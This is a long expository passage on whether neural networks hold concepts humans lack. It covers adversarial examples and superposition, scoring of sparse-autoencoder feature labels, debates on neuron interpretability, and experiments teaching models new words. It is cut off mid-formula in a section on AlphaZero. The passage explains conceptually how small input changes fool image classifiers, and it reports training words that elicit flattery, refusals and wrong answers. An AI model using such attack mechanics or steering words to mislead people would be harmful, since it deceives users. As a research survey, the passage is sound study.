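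The slight alterations must therefore have contained information about what normal cats and dogs look like. Eric Wallace objected that this information came from the first network, which had learned from correct labels. Ilyas and colleagues agreed but replied that only the fragile patterns could have carried it to the second network. With random labels, the second network can also get a little information from visible patterns, but under the fixed rule that information should lower its score.

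Preetum Nakkiran constructed some adversarial examples that don't work this way, and a new network trained on them could not learn to classify normal images. But the 2019 results make it hard to believe that networks respond only to random noise in their training data, since noise would not help them classify new photographs.

The results do not show that the patterns belong to cats and dogs themselves, because the test photographs came from the same collection as the training photographs. If people tended to photograph frogs with one kind of lens and ships with another, traces of the lens would help a network classify new photographs from that collection, even though those traces are not properties of frogs or ships.

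### Artefacts

Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, argues that the choice between a real property and noise leaves out artefacts. Unlike random noise, an artefact is regular and may be useful for prediction, but it depends partly on the system that processes the data. For example, the flare in a photograph helps show where the sun is, but its shape depends on the lens.

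Buckner's own experience provides another example. On sunny days, light flickering through the trees in one German forest reliably gave him a migraine aura, a jagged shape that spreads across the visual field. He had these auras nowhere else in Germany, so an aura perfectly predicted that he was cycling through that forest, even though the aura was not a property of the forest.

The Gibbs phenomenon shows how a calculation can produce an artefact. Suppose a signal jumps from −1 to 1 and back at regular intervals, and an engineer approximates it by adding up sine waves:

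(4/π)[sin x + (sin 3x)/3 + (sin 5x)/5 + ...]

Just after the jump, the sum rises to about 1.18 before settling near 1. Adding more waves moves this peak closer to the jump but doesn't remove it. The peak is 18 degrees after the jump with five waves and 0.72 degrees after it with 125, and its height is about 1.18 in both cases.

The peak is a good sign that a jump has just occurred but a bad measure of the signal, which never rises above 1. A feature that fires at these peaks is mistaken every time if it represents the signal as being above 1, but it may be correct every time if it represents that a jump has just occurred. Buckner similarly points out that what counts as an artefact can depend on what people use the data for.

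A response to an artefact can therefore have content about the world. Astronomers use the way gravity distorts images of distant galaxies to measure the mass that bends their light. Weather radar measures how fast rain is moving using the same effect that makes a train's horn sound higher as the train approaches, although the horn doesn't change. A person can use these effects only after learning how they arise, but training might make a network rely on one without anyone understanding it. On Shea's theory, if a feature that responds to lens flare helps a network because the flare shows where the sun is, the feature represents the sun's position.

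A pattern isn't necessarily an artefact just because people can't detect it. Buckner mentions birds with four kinds of colour receptor, which can see strong contrasts in plumage that looks uniformly dark to people. The difference in the feathers is real, even though only some kinds of eye can detect it.

### What causes adversarial examples?

Buckner suggests comparing methods that differ in kind, since a pattern that only one method finds is more likely to be an artefact of that method. Li, Wang and colleagues ran such a test in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023). They made some images with mainly fragile patterns and others with mainly robust ones. They trained networks on these images using labels, and also using three methods that need no labels, for instance filling in missing patches. They then measured how well a simple classifier performed using what each network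 had learned, as a fraction of its performance when the network was trained by the same method on normal images.

On CIFAR-10, the lowest score across the four methods was 0.791 for robust patterns and 0.307 for fragile ones. Li and colleagues conclude that the fragile patterns are shortcuts that suit one kind of training. The result favours the artefact explanation, but not decisively, because they used a network trained with labels to find the fragile patterns. A property that only this kind of network can detect would also score badly on their test, as the birds' plumage would if most of the judges were human.

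More recent work looks for the cause inside the network. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, argue that a major cause is superposition, Elhage and colleagues' idea that networks store more features than they have dimensions. Activating one such feature slightly activates others whose directions overlap with it. If feature i has activation aᵢ and direction vᵢ, the network's reading for feature j is

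aⱼ + Σ aᵢ(vᵢ · vⱼ), summed over every other feature i

Normally, few other features are active, so their overlaps add little to the reading for feature j. But suppose an attacker raises 50 other features by 0.1 each, and each overlaps with j by 0.1. The reading for j then rises by 50 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.5, even though the image contains nothing of the kind that normally activates j.

Gorton and Lewis varied the amount of superposition in small networks that stored up to 100 features in 20 dimensions and found that networks with more superposition were generally easier to attack. Training the networks to resist attacks also reduced superposition. In a larger image classifier, a strong attack raised the average number of active dictionary entries in a late layer from 126 to 351. They could not vary superposition directly in the larger network, so they do not know how much of that network's vulnerability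 superposition explains.

In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) show that superposition is enough to cause adversarial examples, though they do not think it is always the cause. When a small network had one dimension for each class, all 1,000 attempted attacks failed. When it had fewer dimensions than classes, attacks succeeded and closely matched those predicted from the overlaps between features.

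Their results also weaken an argument that the patterns must be real. The same adversarial example often fools several networks, which Ilyas and colleagues explained by saying that the networks had learned the same patterns from the data. Stevinson and colleagues found that only 5% of attacks transferred between their small networks when the inputs varied independently, but 98% did when strong correlations in the data made the networks arrange their features in nearly the same way. Networks trained on similar data can therefore share an artefact, so the fact that one example fools several networks is weak evidence that the pattern is a property of the things in the images.

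However, interference does little to support the general sceptic. If we call the extra 0.5 an error, we assume that feature j should not have responded to that image, and therefore that it has correctness conditions. A sceptic who denies this can say only that the response had an unusual cause. Gorton and Lewis also suggest that training on wrongly labelled images succeeds because the attacks contain interfering combinations of useful features. In that case, a combination could be an artefact even if each feature in it represents something.

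Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, offer a different explanation. They started with random noise and adjusted it until a network was more than 90% confident that it showed, say, a cat. They repeated this many times to estimate how many independent ways such images can vary. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 dimensions. A standard network's "cat" images varied along about 3,060 of them, while natural photographs of a single class varied along only about 10 to 20. Because the network's category fills so much of the space, almost any image is close to one the network would call a cat.

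Across 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional categories were harder to fool, as this explanation predicts. The comparison with people is less exact, because it uses only natural photographs, and people would also recognize a cat in other images, such as a photograph with faint speckles added. But much of the network's category consists of images that look like noise, and ordinary training doesn't penalize the network for including them. In a model that matches images to text, a string of random letters produced a category with about as many dimensions as "a photo of a bedroom" did. So a network's confidence that an image belongs to a category is poor evidence that the image has some property people have missed.

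Researchers have not agreed on a single cause of adversarial vulnerability. *On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models* (2026) lists several explanations still in use, including fragile patterns, the shape of the boundaries between categories, and networks that respond too strongly to small changes. It then investigates another.

### Telling a tracked property from an artefact

Researchers can look for the source of a response by changing the network, the sensor or the world separately. The invented colour feature might respond to the light itself or to something the camera does to it. These tests would help to decide:

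| Test | If the feature tracks the light | If it responds to an artefact of the camera |
|---|---|---|
| Use a different kind of camera and retrain | A feature for the same light appears again | No such feature appears, or it picks out different cases |
| Change only the part of the camera suspected of causing the artefact | The feature still picks out the same light, perhaps after recalibration | The response changes or disappears |
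| Change only the light, and measure it with a spectrometer | The response follows the measured wavelength | The response follows the wavelength only where the artefact does |

No single test is conclusive. A second camera might be unable to detect the difference. It might also share the artefact, just as every microphone beside a railway line picks up the change in pitch of a passing horn. A microphone on the train would not pick up that change, so the best comparison changes whatever researchers suspect is causing the effect. In a network, that might be the number of dimensions in a layer, as in Stevinson and colleagues' experiment, or the method for finding features, since sparse autoencoders can create artefacts too.

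Buckner proposes testing whether a feature is an artefact by intervening on the world. Changing the feature's activation and watching the output is not enough, because a network can use artefacts too. Medicine that stopped his migraine aura would change nothing about the forest. Suppose instead that a network predicts how proteins fold from a complex pattern spread along the whole molecule. If chemists could change that pattern in real proteins and produce the folds the network predicted, this would be strong evidence that the pattern is not an artefact, even if nobody had a concept for it. Buckner thinks that requiring such an intervention might be too strict for some sciences. Astronomers, for example, cannot rearrange galaxies to check what a network has found in their images.

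## What measurements show about features without good labels

Nobody has yet confirmed that a particular network feature matches no human concept. Researchers have found many features with poor labels, but poor labels have more ordinary explanations. A feature may combine several familiar things or be a fragment of something larger. The sparse autoencoder may have created it, or the labeller may have described it badly. Researchers have to rule out all of these explanations before concluding that a feature matches no human concept.

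### How researchers score a label

In a test called simulation, a language model reads a label and some new text, then predicts how strongly the feature activates on each word. *NeuronScope* (2026) defines the label's score as the correlation between the predictions â and the real activations a:

Score = Corr(â, a)

A score of 1 means that the predictions rise and fall in exact proportion to the real activations, and a score near 0 means that the label is little help in predicting them.

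Simulation is expensive, so researchers often give the model simpler tasks. In detection, it predicts whether the feature activates anywhere in an excerpt. In fuzzing, it predicts whether the feature activates on the highlighted words in an excerpt. According to *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026), a system based on these tests can process 1.5 million features for about $1,300, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods. The cheaper scores have a correlation of only 0.61 with simulation scores, so whether a label looks poor depends partly on the test.

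In the opposite test, from *SAGE* (2025), a language model is given only the label and writes new sentences to fit it. A sentence succeeds if it activates the feature more than half as strongly as the strongest known example. This test catches labels that are too broad, such as "yellow" for the invented colour feature, which most yellow light does not activate.

All these scores depend on how good the label is, so a bad label can make an understandable feature look mysterious. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) therefore recommends methods that need no label. In one of them, intruder detection, a judge has to pick out the one excerpt that doesn't activate the feature from several that do.

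*Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) shows that a label's score can be a poor guide to how the feature behaves. A language model wrote new passages to resemble the examples that activated each feature. For eight features with labels scoring above 0.9, none of the new passages activated the feature, although in three cases the passages may have been the problem. Other features had labels scoring 0.6 or less but activated on at least 80% of the new passages, and most of those examined looked interpretable. The language model could apparently continue the pattern in the examples even when the label described it badly.

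Some scores hardly depend on the label. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) examined 1,001 stored fuzzing tests for 500 features of GPT-2 small. The excerpts tended to have the feature's strongest activation at the centre, so the position of the highlighting could reveal the answer. A simple rule that used only the highlighting reached a balanced accuracy of 0.979 (chance is 0.5), compared with 0.838 for the language models that had read the labels. Simulation on more natural excerpts did depend on the labels. Across 49 features, the correlation was 0.331 with the real labels and 0.013 with shuffled ones.

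### How often labels fail

Estimates of how many features people can understand range from almost none to nearly all. Nick Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), recalls two discouraging results from 2023. A project at OpenAI found about 1.7% of a language model's neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. In an Anthropic study of a small model, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it.

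Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, now gives very different figures for a newer language model, Qwen3-32B. In preliminary audits, about 90% of "neuron poles" had one main function, about 7% had two related functions, and 2–4% were not yet understood. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, so a neuron that can be positive or negative has two. Qwen3-32B has 64 layers of 25,600 neurons each, or about 3.3 million poles, so roughly 66,000 to 131,000 poles would not yet be understood.

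People have had less success with a model that learned from molecules. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used intruder detection on 141 features from Boltz-1, which predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules. The judge had to pick out one intruder shown with four genuine examples, so guessing would succeed 20% of the time. By an ordinary statistical test, the judge beat chance on 61 features, or 43%. The other 80 may still match human concepts. The judge may not have known enough biology, or the examples may not have shown the property clearly.

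These figures come from different kinds of features and different tests, so they do not show a steady improvement. Cammarata warns that the Qwen3 percentages depend on what counts as "one thing" and on whether weak activations are included. But the 2023 results are clearly a poor guide to how much of a current language model people can understand.

### Mixtures of familiar concepts

A feature may be hard to label because it responds to several things that people already understand. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* tried to reproduce some of Anthropic's best-known results with public sparse autoencoders for the language model Llama 3.1. It found features and used them to change the model's output. But some features activated in unexpected ways, and features with similar themes were hard to tell apart. The effect of changing a feature also depended heavily on the layer, the context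 and the size of the change.

The coffee feature in the title is an odd mixture, but describing it doesn't require a new concept. People have concepts of both coffee and coffins, and the two words start with the same four letters. A label could mention both the drink and the spelling.

Some neurons that seem to mix unrelated concepts may respond to a single pattern. In InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network, one neuron responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers cited it for years as evidence that networks combine unrelated concepts. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarizing an article in *MIT Technology Review*, reports that Cammarata now thinks the neuron responds to a V shape that cats and cars have in common. If so, people already had a concept that matched the neuron but missed it because they were looking for an object rather than a shape.

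### Fragments of a larger structure

Some features make little sense until researchers see them alongside others. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic studied how the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in text of a fixed width. The model has to track how many characters are on the line and whether the next word will fit. In one family of its sparse autoencoder features, each feature activated over a different range of character counts, and the ranges overlapped.

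Someone who saw only one of these features might find no common topic in its strongest examples, since any word can appear 40 characters into a line. When the researchers ordered the features by character count, it was obvious that the activations lay along a curve, and that moving along the curve corresponded to moving along the line of text. The autoencoder had cut this curve into pieces, which were the separate features.

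The researchers intervened on this structure and confirmed that the model used it to decide when to start a new line. They also found sequences of characters that disrupted the model's counting, similar to how visual illusions mislead people. This supports describing the structure as a representation of character count, because these sequences could make the model's estimate wrong. The researchers could label the structure with an existing concept once they looked at the whole family of features together.

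Dense features, which activate on a large share of all words, are also hard to label because their strongest examples cover many topics. Researchers had suspected that sparse autoencoders created these features by mistake. In 2025 Xiaoqing Sun, Alessandro Stolfo and colleagues found that many came in pairs pointing in opposite directions. An ordinary sparse autoencoder entry cannot be negative, so representing both directions along a line in activation space takes two entries.

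Sun and colleagues then removed the part of the activations that the dense features covered and trained new autoencoders on the rest. Few new dense features appeared, so the original ones probably reflected something in the network. Some tracked position in the text, some tracked parts of speech, and some affected how widely the model spread probability over possible next words. People can understand all of these, but a labeller looking for a topic would miss them.

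The same problem may affect the results for Boltz-1. Researchers found almost no clearly interpretable features in one high-frequency band. Those features could still have a describable role, because intruder detection depends on seeing what a few examples have in common.

### Artefacts of the sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder can also produce features that reveal little about the original network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) compares this problem with a brain-scanning experiment in which researchers showed a dead salmon pictures of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain activity that seemed related to the people's emotions. Similarly, sparse autoencoders and other interpretability methods can give plausible explanations of networks whose weights are still random. This may happen because text already has a lot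 of structure, and random weights preserve much of it.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used a normally trained network but restricted the training of part of the autoencoder. In one version, the encoder kept its random starting weights, so training could not affect which inputs activated each feature. About 30% of the features still had label scores above 0.7, and many appeared to represent abstract concepts. A good label is therefore weak evidence that the autoencoder has found a unit the network uses.

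Poor labels may be more common among features that depend on the random starting point of training. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) retrained an autoencoder from different starting points and found that the share of features with a perfect detection score was about 4.5 times larger among those that reappeared than among those that did not. Some of the features that did not reappear could still be parts of something real, if each run divides the same region of activation space differently.

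The link between stability and good labels is less clear in Boltz-1. Stable and unstable features that activated equally often did not differ in interpretability, because almost none in either group were clearly interpretable. A broader sample did show a link, but partly because it included amino acid features, which were stable and interpretable by construction.

Even a stable feature with a good label may have little effect in the network. Pierucci and colleagues describe experiments by Menon and colleagues on models trained on formal languages, which have exact grammatical rules. Some autoencoder features correlated with understandable properties of the input but had little effect on the model's computation. Researchers can identify such features by intervening on them, but not by refining their labels. The results also depended on how the researchers trained the autoencoder.

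### Weak labellers and missing concepts

A better labeller can sometimes find a concept that an earlier one missed. *SAEExplainer* (2026) compared labels from a language model trained to label features with those on Neuronpedia, a public collection of features. Neuronpedia labelled one feature as instructions for web development, but text written to fit that label did not activate it at all. The new labeller narrowed the description to the programming language Dart, including some of its specific terms, and text based on this label activated the feature strongly. Another label was "third-person singular verbs", but the feature responded to the word "Hates" in film titles.

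Both features had looked like poor matches for a broad concept, but they turned out to be narrow and easy to describe. These two examples were chosen to show the method at its best, so we can't use them to estimate how many poor labels a better labeller could fix.

A feature that is stable, affects the network's computation and gets poor labels has all three signs that Pierucci and colleagues look for, but this does not show that a concept is missing. The feature would also have to remain hard to label when researchers studied it with its neighbours and used better labellers. The line-length features, for example, could have shown all three signs before anyone studied them together.

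### Are neurons readable after all?

Cammarata argues that researchers gave up on interpreting individual neurons too soon and created some of their own difficulties by relying on sparse autoencoders. Almost no neurons in the final layer of InceptionV1 were easy to interpret. After design changes meant to help deep layers learn, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret, even though the size of the network and its training data stayed the same.

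Cammarata explains many remaining mixtures by "recursive generalization", in which a neuron gradually extends its response to related things. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually the phrase "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final neuron might think these responses were unrelated. Another neuron, for the *Titanic*, often detected that the next word would be "boat". It seemed to have several unrelated functions because the labelling tool used only the preceding words.

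A companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tested these ideas on another Qwen model. Given a neuron's label, a language model could predict with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would activate in a passage. But the passages that did not activate the neuron were random text, and a label like "yellow" can pass such an easy test even when the feature is much narrower. In a harder test, the researchers switched off a neuron and replaced its strong activations with values predicted from its label. This repaired 73% of the damage they considered repairable. They also used the labels to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion words and word fragments.

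*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, 2026) examines what neurons contribute to a model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama 3.1 activated for both a password-cracking program and a question about the author of a Gospel. These inputs have little in common, but in both cases the neuron made the model more likely to write "John", which appears in the names of both the program (John the Ripper) and the Gospel (the Gospel of John). The neuron's automatic label, which described only its inputs, did not mention the name.

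Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This is good evidence that neurons don't usually mix concepts arbitrarily. It is weaker evidence about whether some outputs match no human concept, because they read the neurons' outputs with a method that links directions in activation space to words. If no word suited an output, the method could only return the nearest words.

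*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides independent support for studying neurons directly. It found that a model's computations could be traced through neurons about as sparsely as through autoencoder features. But *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) questions how far the result of the companion study by Tigges and colleagues generalizes. Tigges and colleagues kept only the strongest 7.8% of neurons active in the parts of the model they tested, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. For the same rise in error, the Gemma 3 models in the later study had to keep between 21.5% and 37.9%. This share fell as models grew, but the largest Gemma 3 model still needed about twenty times as many neurons per word as the smallest.

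Labels that work for a few very strong activations may omit much of what some models use. The text used to test a label also matters. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) points out that one purpose of this research is to anticipate what models will do in unfamiliar situations. A label that predicts a neuron's activations well on ordinary text might not predict them well in those situations.

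Other critics reject the larger claim. According to *Media Monitor*, Chris Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center says that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of leading models. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's could both be roughly right, because knowing what most neurons respond to is very different from knowing how millions of them work together to produce an answer.

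### How much of an activation survives translation into words

Researchers can try to describe everything in an activation at once instead of labelling features one at a time. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two language models to do this. The first turns an activation h into a few paragraphs of text. The second uses only that text to produce ĥ, an estimate of the original activation. Training rewards both models for making ĥ close to h.

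They measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

Here h̄ is the average activation and E is the average over many activations. A method that always guessed h̄ would score 0, and perfect reconstruction would score 1. The trained systems scored between 0.6 and 0.8 on three Claude models. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports a score of 0.70 in an outside replication on a Qwen model.

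The descriptions this method produces could in principle encode information in a way unrelated to the ordinary meanings of their words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French, and the scores fell only slightly. They also changed a description of a planned rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse", turned it back into an activation and added the difference to the model. The model changed its rhyme as intended about half the time. The descriptions therefore carry information in their ordinary meanings, though they also include many false details. For example, a description of text about Korean historical records named a specific source that the text did not mention.

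Some of the missing 20–40% of an activation may be noise, or detail that would not fit into a few paragraphs. Some of it reflects limited training, since the systems' scores started at about 0.3–0.4 and rose steadily with training. The score therefore doesn't show that 20–40% of an activation has no human description.

The part that survives also isn't limited to things people have concepts for. Suppose a feature that matches no human concept always activates on Korean historical records. If the description includes "Korean historical records", the second model can learn to include that feature when it rebuilds the activation, even though the text never describes what the feature represents. The fraction measures how well words predict an activation, and predicting an activation is easier than stating everything it represents.

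### What a model is poised to say

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues ask how much of an activation is in a form that the model could readily put into words. For each word or word fragment in the model's vocabulary, they find a direction in activation space that makes the model more likely to produce it, now or later. They find these directions by measuring how small changes in activations affect the output, averaged over a thousand texts. The "J-space" part of an activation is the closest match to it that they can make by adding up a few of these directions, usually no more than 25.

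The J-space part never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in activations. In another experiment, the researchers asked the model about familiar concepts and recorded how it represented each one. On average, only 6–7% of the variance in these representations was in J-space. The model represented even ordinary concepts mostly outside J-space, so the 10% figure doesn't show that the other 90% or more of what a model represents is beyond words.

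The small J-space part strongly affected what the model could report. The researchers asked the model to think of an item from a category such as sports, then swapped its choice for another. Swapping only the J-space part put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped only the rest.

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a similar division in how Claude handled a Spanish passage. When researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in J-space, Claude said the passage was in French and named Victor Hugo when asked for an author who wrote in that language, but it continued the passage in fluent Spanish. The information that kept it writing in Spanish was outside the part they had changed, but people do have a concept of Spanish.

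This resembles the difference between knowing a grammatical rule well enough to speak and being able to reason about it. The contents of J-space also come closer to the recombination standard for concepts. When researchers replaced "France" with "China" in J-space, the model's answers about the capital, language, continent and currency all changed. Without J-space, the model could still write fluently and answer simple questions, but it could barely reason in several steps.

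So representations outside J-space are often nonconceptual by the recombination standard but still match human concepts, because people can describe them even when the model cannot readily do so. The model could also have representations that it combines freely but has no word for. The method would tend to miss these, because it starts from the model's vocabulary. It finds only concepts that fit a single word or word fragment, although Gurnee and colleagues propose extensions for longer phrases.

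### Why nobody has an unbiased count

Many other methods also start with concepts people already have. To find out whether a model represents deception, for example, researchers collect examples of deception and look for activations that distinguish them from other text. This can find the concept they had in mind, but not one they had never thought of. Pierucci and colleagues therefore say that interpretability research does not provide an "unbiased census" of what models represent. It may find familiar concepts because those are the ones researchers look for.

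Sparse autoencoders avoid this problem at first, because their training uses no labels. But researchers often choose between autoencoders by how well other models can label each one's features. If they keep the version with the best scores, they may discard one that represents unfamiliar distinctions more accurately. Some labelling systems also set aside features that mainly track position or respond to only a few words. The Boltz-1 study sampled only features between the 20th and 60th percentiles of activation frequency. These choices have good practical reasons, but each one changes which features get counted.

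Researchers could reduce the bias by choosing features at random from those that affect the network's output, before anyone tries to label them. They would still have to decide what counts as one feature. If an autoencoder splits a single curve into ten features that nobody can label separately, researchers would record ten failures by counting each feature, but might record one success if they counted the whole curve and gave it a label such as "number of characters on the line".

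## Can people acquire the missing concepts?

People may be able to learn a concept that fits a feature even if none of their current concepts match it. Naming the feature is easier than learning such a concept. Cappelen and Dever, for example, invented the word "gloobish" to apply to whatever an AI system's unfamiliar category applies to. But people can have a word defined this way without understanding the category.

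### Two kinds of deference

Cappelen and Dever distinguish semantic from metasemantic deference. In semantic deference, the AI system is part of what the word means, so "gloobish" means "has the feature that the AI system picks out when its red light flashes". Anyone can introduce such a word, but they learn nothing by doing so. Similarly, someone who knows no Greek could stipulate that "iliadic" means whatever the opening words of the *Iliad* mean, but they would know no more than if they had quoted the Greek.

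In metasemantic deference, the system helps give the word its meaning but is not part of that meaning. If the system picks out a property P, "gloobish" means P. Suppose people call light "gloobish" when the invented colour feature fires for it, and engineers later retrain the network so that the feature fires at 600 nanometres instead. Light at 600 nanometres is now gloobish under semantic deference, but under metasemantic deference the word still refers to the old band of 583 to 586 nanometres.

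Cappelen and Dever see metasemantic deference as one possible way to make an AI system's contents our own, but they are unsure how to achieve it. Deferring to an expert partly involves respecting the expert and assuming that the expert knows more. We may not be able to respect an AI system, or it may not have knowledge in the same sense. Even if we can defer to it, human deference might not transfer meaning from a system whose contents arise differently from ours. If those contents depend on causal contact, interacting with the system for long enough might suffice. If they depend on conventions of trust and truthfulness, the system may be unable to take part in them.

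Even if someone acquired the concept "gloobish" by deference, they might be unable to recognize a gloobish bird. They could combine the concept with others, for example by wondering whether gloobish birds migrate earlier, but they would fail the re-identification condition, which requires recognizing the same thing again with reasonable consistency.

Cappelen and Dever suggest that people might learn an unfamiliar category from examples, but recognize that these may not be enough. If every example of light in the band comes from the same kind of lamp, a learner cannot tell from them whether the word means the light or the lamp.

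### Why coin new words?

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that people need new words for machines' concepts, and for human concepts that they want to teach to machines. They assume that people and machines divide up the world differently, even where they seem to agree. For example, OpenAI researchers found a neuron that largely tracked whether a text was positive or negative, which became known as the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues would call what it tracks sentiment_M, with M for "machine", as a reminder that it may differ from what people mean by sentiment. The invented colour feature would similarly represent yellow_M. This name doesn't indicate that the band is only 3 nanometres wide, but it discourages people from assuming that the feature covers all yellow light.

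Hewitt and colleagues accept that people may be able to describe anything with the words they have, but argue that long descriptions are hard to use. If English had no word for "house", people would have to describe one every time they mentioned it, and they could not easily form words like "houseboat" and "courthouse". A good word also has the right level of detail. A word for the exact arrangement of chairs around a table would hardly ever be useful again, while "thing" applies to so much that it conveys little.

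Another objection is that the gap will close by itself as models improve. Hewitt and colleagues expect superhuman systems to widen it, since by definition people don't yet know how to do what those systems can do. Their conclusion doesn't follow, because a system can outperform people by doing more calculation with familiar concepts. A pocket calculator, for example, is better at long division than any person, but it has no concept that people lack.

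Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that people can refer to a concept without understanding it. They borrow the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's idea of a zone of things that learners cannot yet do alone but can do with help. A new word is most likely to succeed if its concept is in that zone.

In one early experiment, researchers had the language model Gemma score several of its own answers to each question. They then trained a new word, good_M, on the difference between the highest- and lowest-scoring answers. When asked for "extremely good_M" answers, Gemma produced ones it scored 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.2 for "extremely not good_M" ones. A request for an extremely not good_M tiramisu recipe produced a refusal that warned about hazardous ingredients. Refusals were often among the answers Gemma scored lowest.

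People can learn something about Gemma's scoring from this, but they learn it in familiar terms, such as "refusals score badly". To have the concept good_M, even by the sorting standard, they would need to be able to predict Gemma's scores for new answers.

### Teaching a word to a model

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, tested this method in more detail on Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small open model. A language model first converts each word or word fragment into a list of numbers called its embedding. The researchers added a new word, gave it the embedding of a neutral word such as "single" to start with, and froze the rest of the model. They then added a request such as "Give me a gloobish answer" to many questions and adjusted only the new embedding, e. In the simplest version, training minimizes the average value of

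−log p(y | x, e)

Here x is the question with the request, y is an answer that shows the intended concept, and p is the probability the model gives to that answer. A version that worked better also used the model's ordinary answers as examples of what to avoid. Nothing else in the model changes, so it behaves exactly as before when the new word is absent.

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues tried seven simple concepts, with 2,100 training examples for each. They measured how far the new word moved the model's answers from their ordinary character towards that of the training examples:

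Score = (x − b) / (t − b)

In this formula, b is the average measurement for ordinary answers, t is the average for the training examples, and x is the average for answers to requests that include the new word. For example, ordinary answers averaged 42.9 sentences, and the training examples for "single-sentence" averaged 1.2. The new word scored 98%, which corresponds to an average of about two sentences.

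The researchers then asked the model what each word meant, which they call self-verbalization. They put 12 questions to it, such as what characterizes answers of this kind, and a stronger model condensed the replies into a single description. They also asked for one-word synonyms. Since a model can easily make up a definition, they checked the results with "plug-in evaluation", in which the description or synonym replaces the new word in the request. If it has captured the meaning, the model's answers should change in the same way. They obtained these scores:

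| Concept | New word | Model's description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Single-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of the word "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusals | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |

The descriptions averaged 83%, not far below the new words' 92%, although nobody had trained the model to describe these words. But a description can score well without being accurate. The one for wrong answers included instructions to reply with random words or strings of characters. Such replies are certainly wrong, which may be why the description scored 127%. A person who learned the concept from that description might not count a fluent answer with a false date as an example.

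### Synonyms that work only for models

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues use the term "machine-only synonyms" for synonyms that change a model's answers even though people would not expect them to. When they asked Gemma for synonyms of the word they had trained to produce single-sentence answers, one suggestion was "lack". Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" reduced its average answer from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same phrase reduced the median answer of Gemini 2.5 Flash, another Google model, from 37 sentences to 4.

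People already have the concept of brevity. Only its connection to the word "lack" is unfamiliar here, and anyone who reads about the experiment can learn to use the word this way. So a machine-only synonym is not evidence that people are missing a concept. It does show that plug-in evaluation measures how a description affects a model, not whether a person would understand it.

Some of the odd synonyms may also be left over from the start of training, which the researchers began from the embedding of "single". For the word that made the model use "like" more often, Gemma produced "solitary", "lone" and "isolated", which are all close to "single". None of them scored above 2%. "Unrivaled" is close to "single" too, but it scored 25% for flattery, perhaps because flatterers use it.

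In a separate experiment, the researchers trained three new words together, one each for answers that were short, contained more numbers, or were "likely". An answer counted as likely if Gemini gave it a higher probability than a reference answer. People can understand this definition, but they would presumably struggle to tell which answers meet it. With the new word, 67% of Gemma's answers were likely, compared with 28% when the prompt contained five examples instead. When Gemma was asked for answers that were both likely and numerical, 24% were likely, compared with 11% with examples. Gemma could combine the new concept with another to some extent.

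In all these experiments the model was the learner, and the researchers had chosen the concepts. To use the method on an unmatched feature, they could train a word on answers that strongly activate the feature and then ask the model to describe the word. They would still need to test the description on people, for example by asking readers which of two new answers activates the feature.

### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

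In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025, first released in 2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried to teach people concepts that the researchers had not chosen in advance. AlphaZero is a superhuman chess program that learned by playing against itself, without human games.

AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring how the game might continue. Schut and colleagues recorded the network's activations along the continuation it preferred and along worse ones. They then looked for a direction v in activation space, with few non-zero entries, that satisfied this condition at every step t:

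v · zₜ⁺ ≥ v · zₜ⁻

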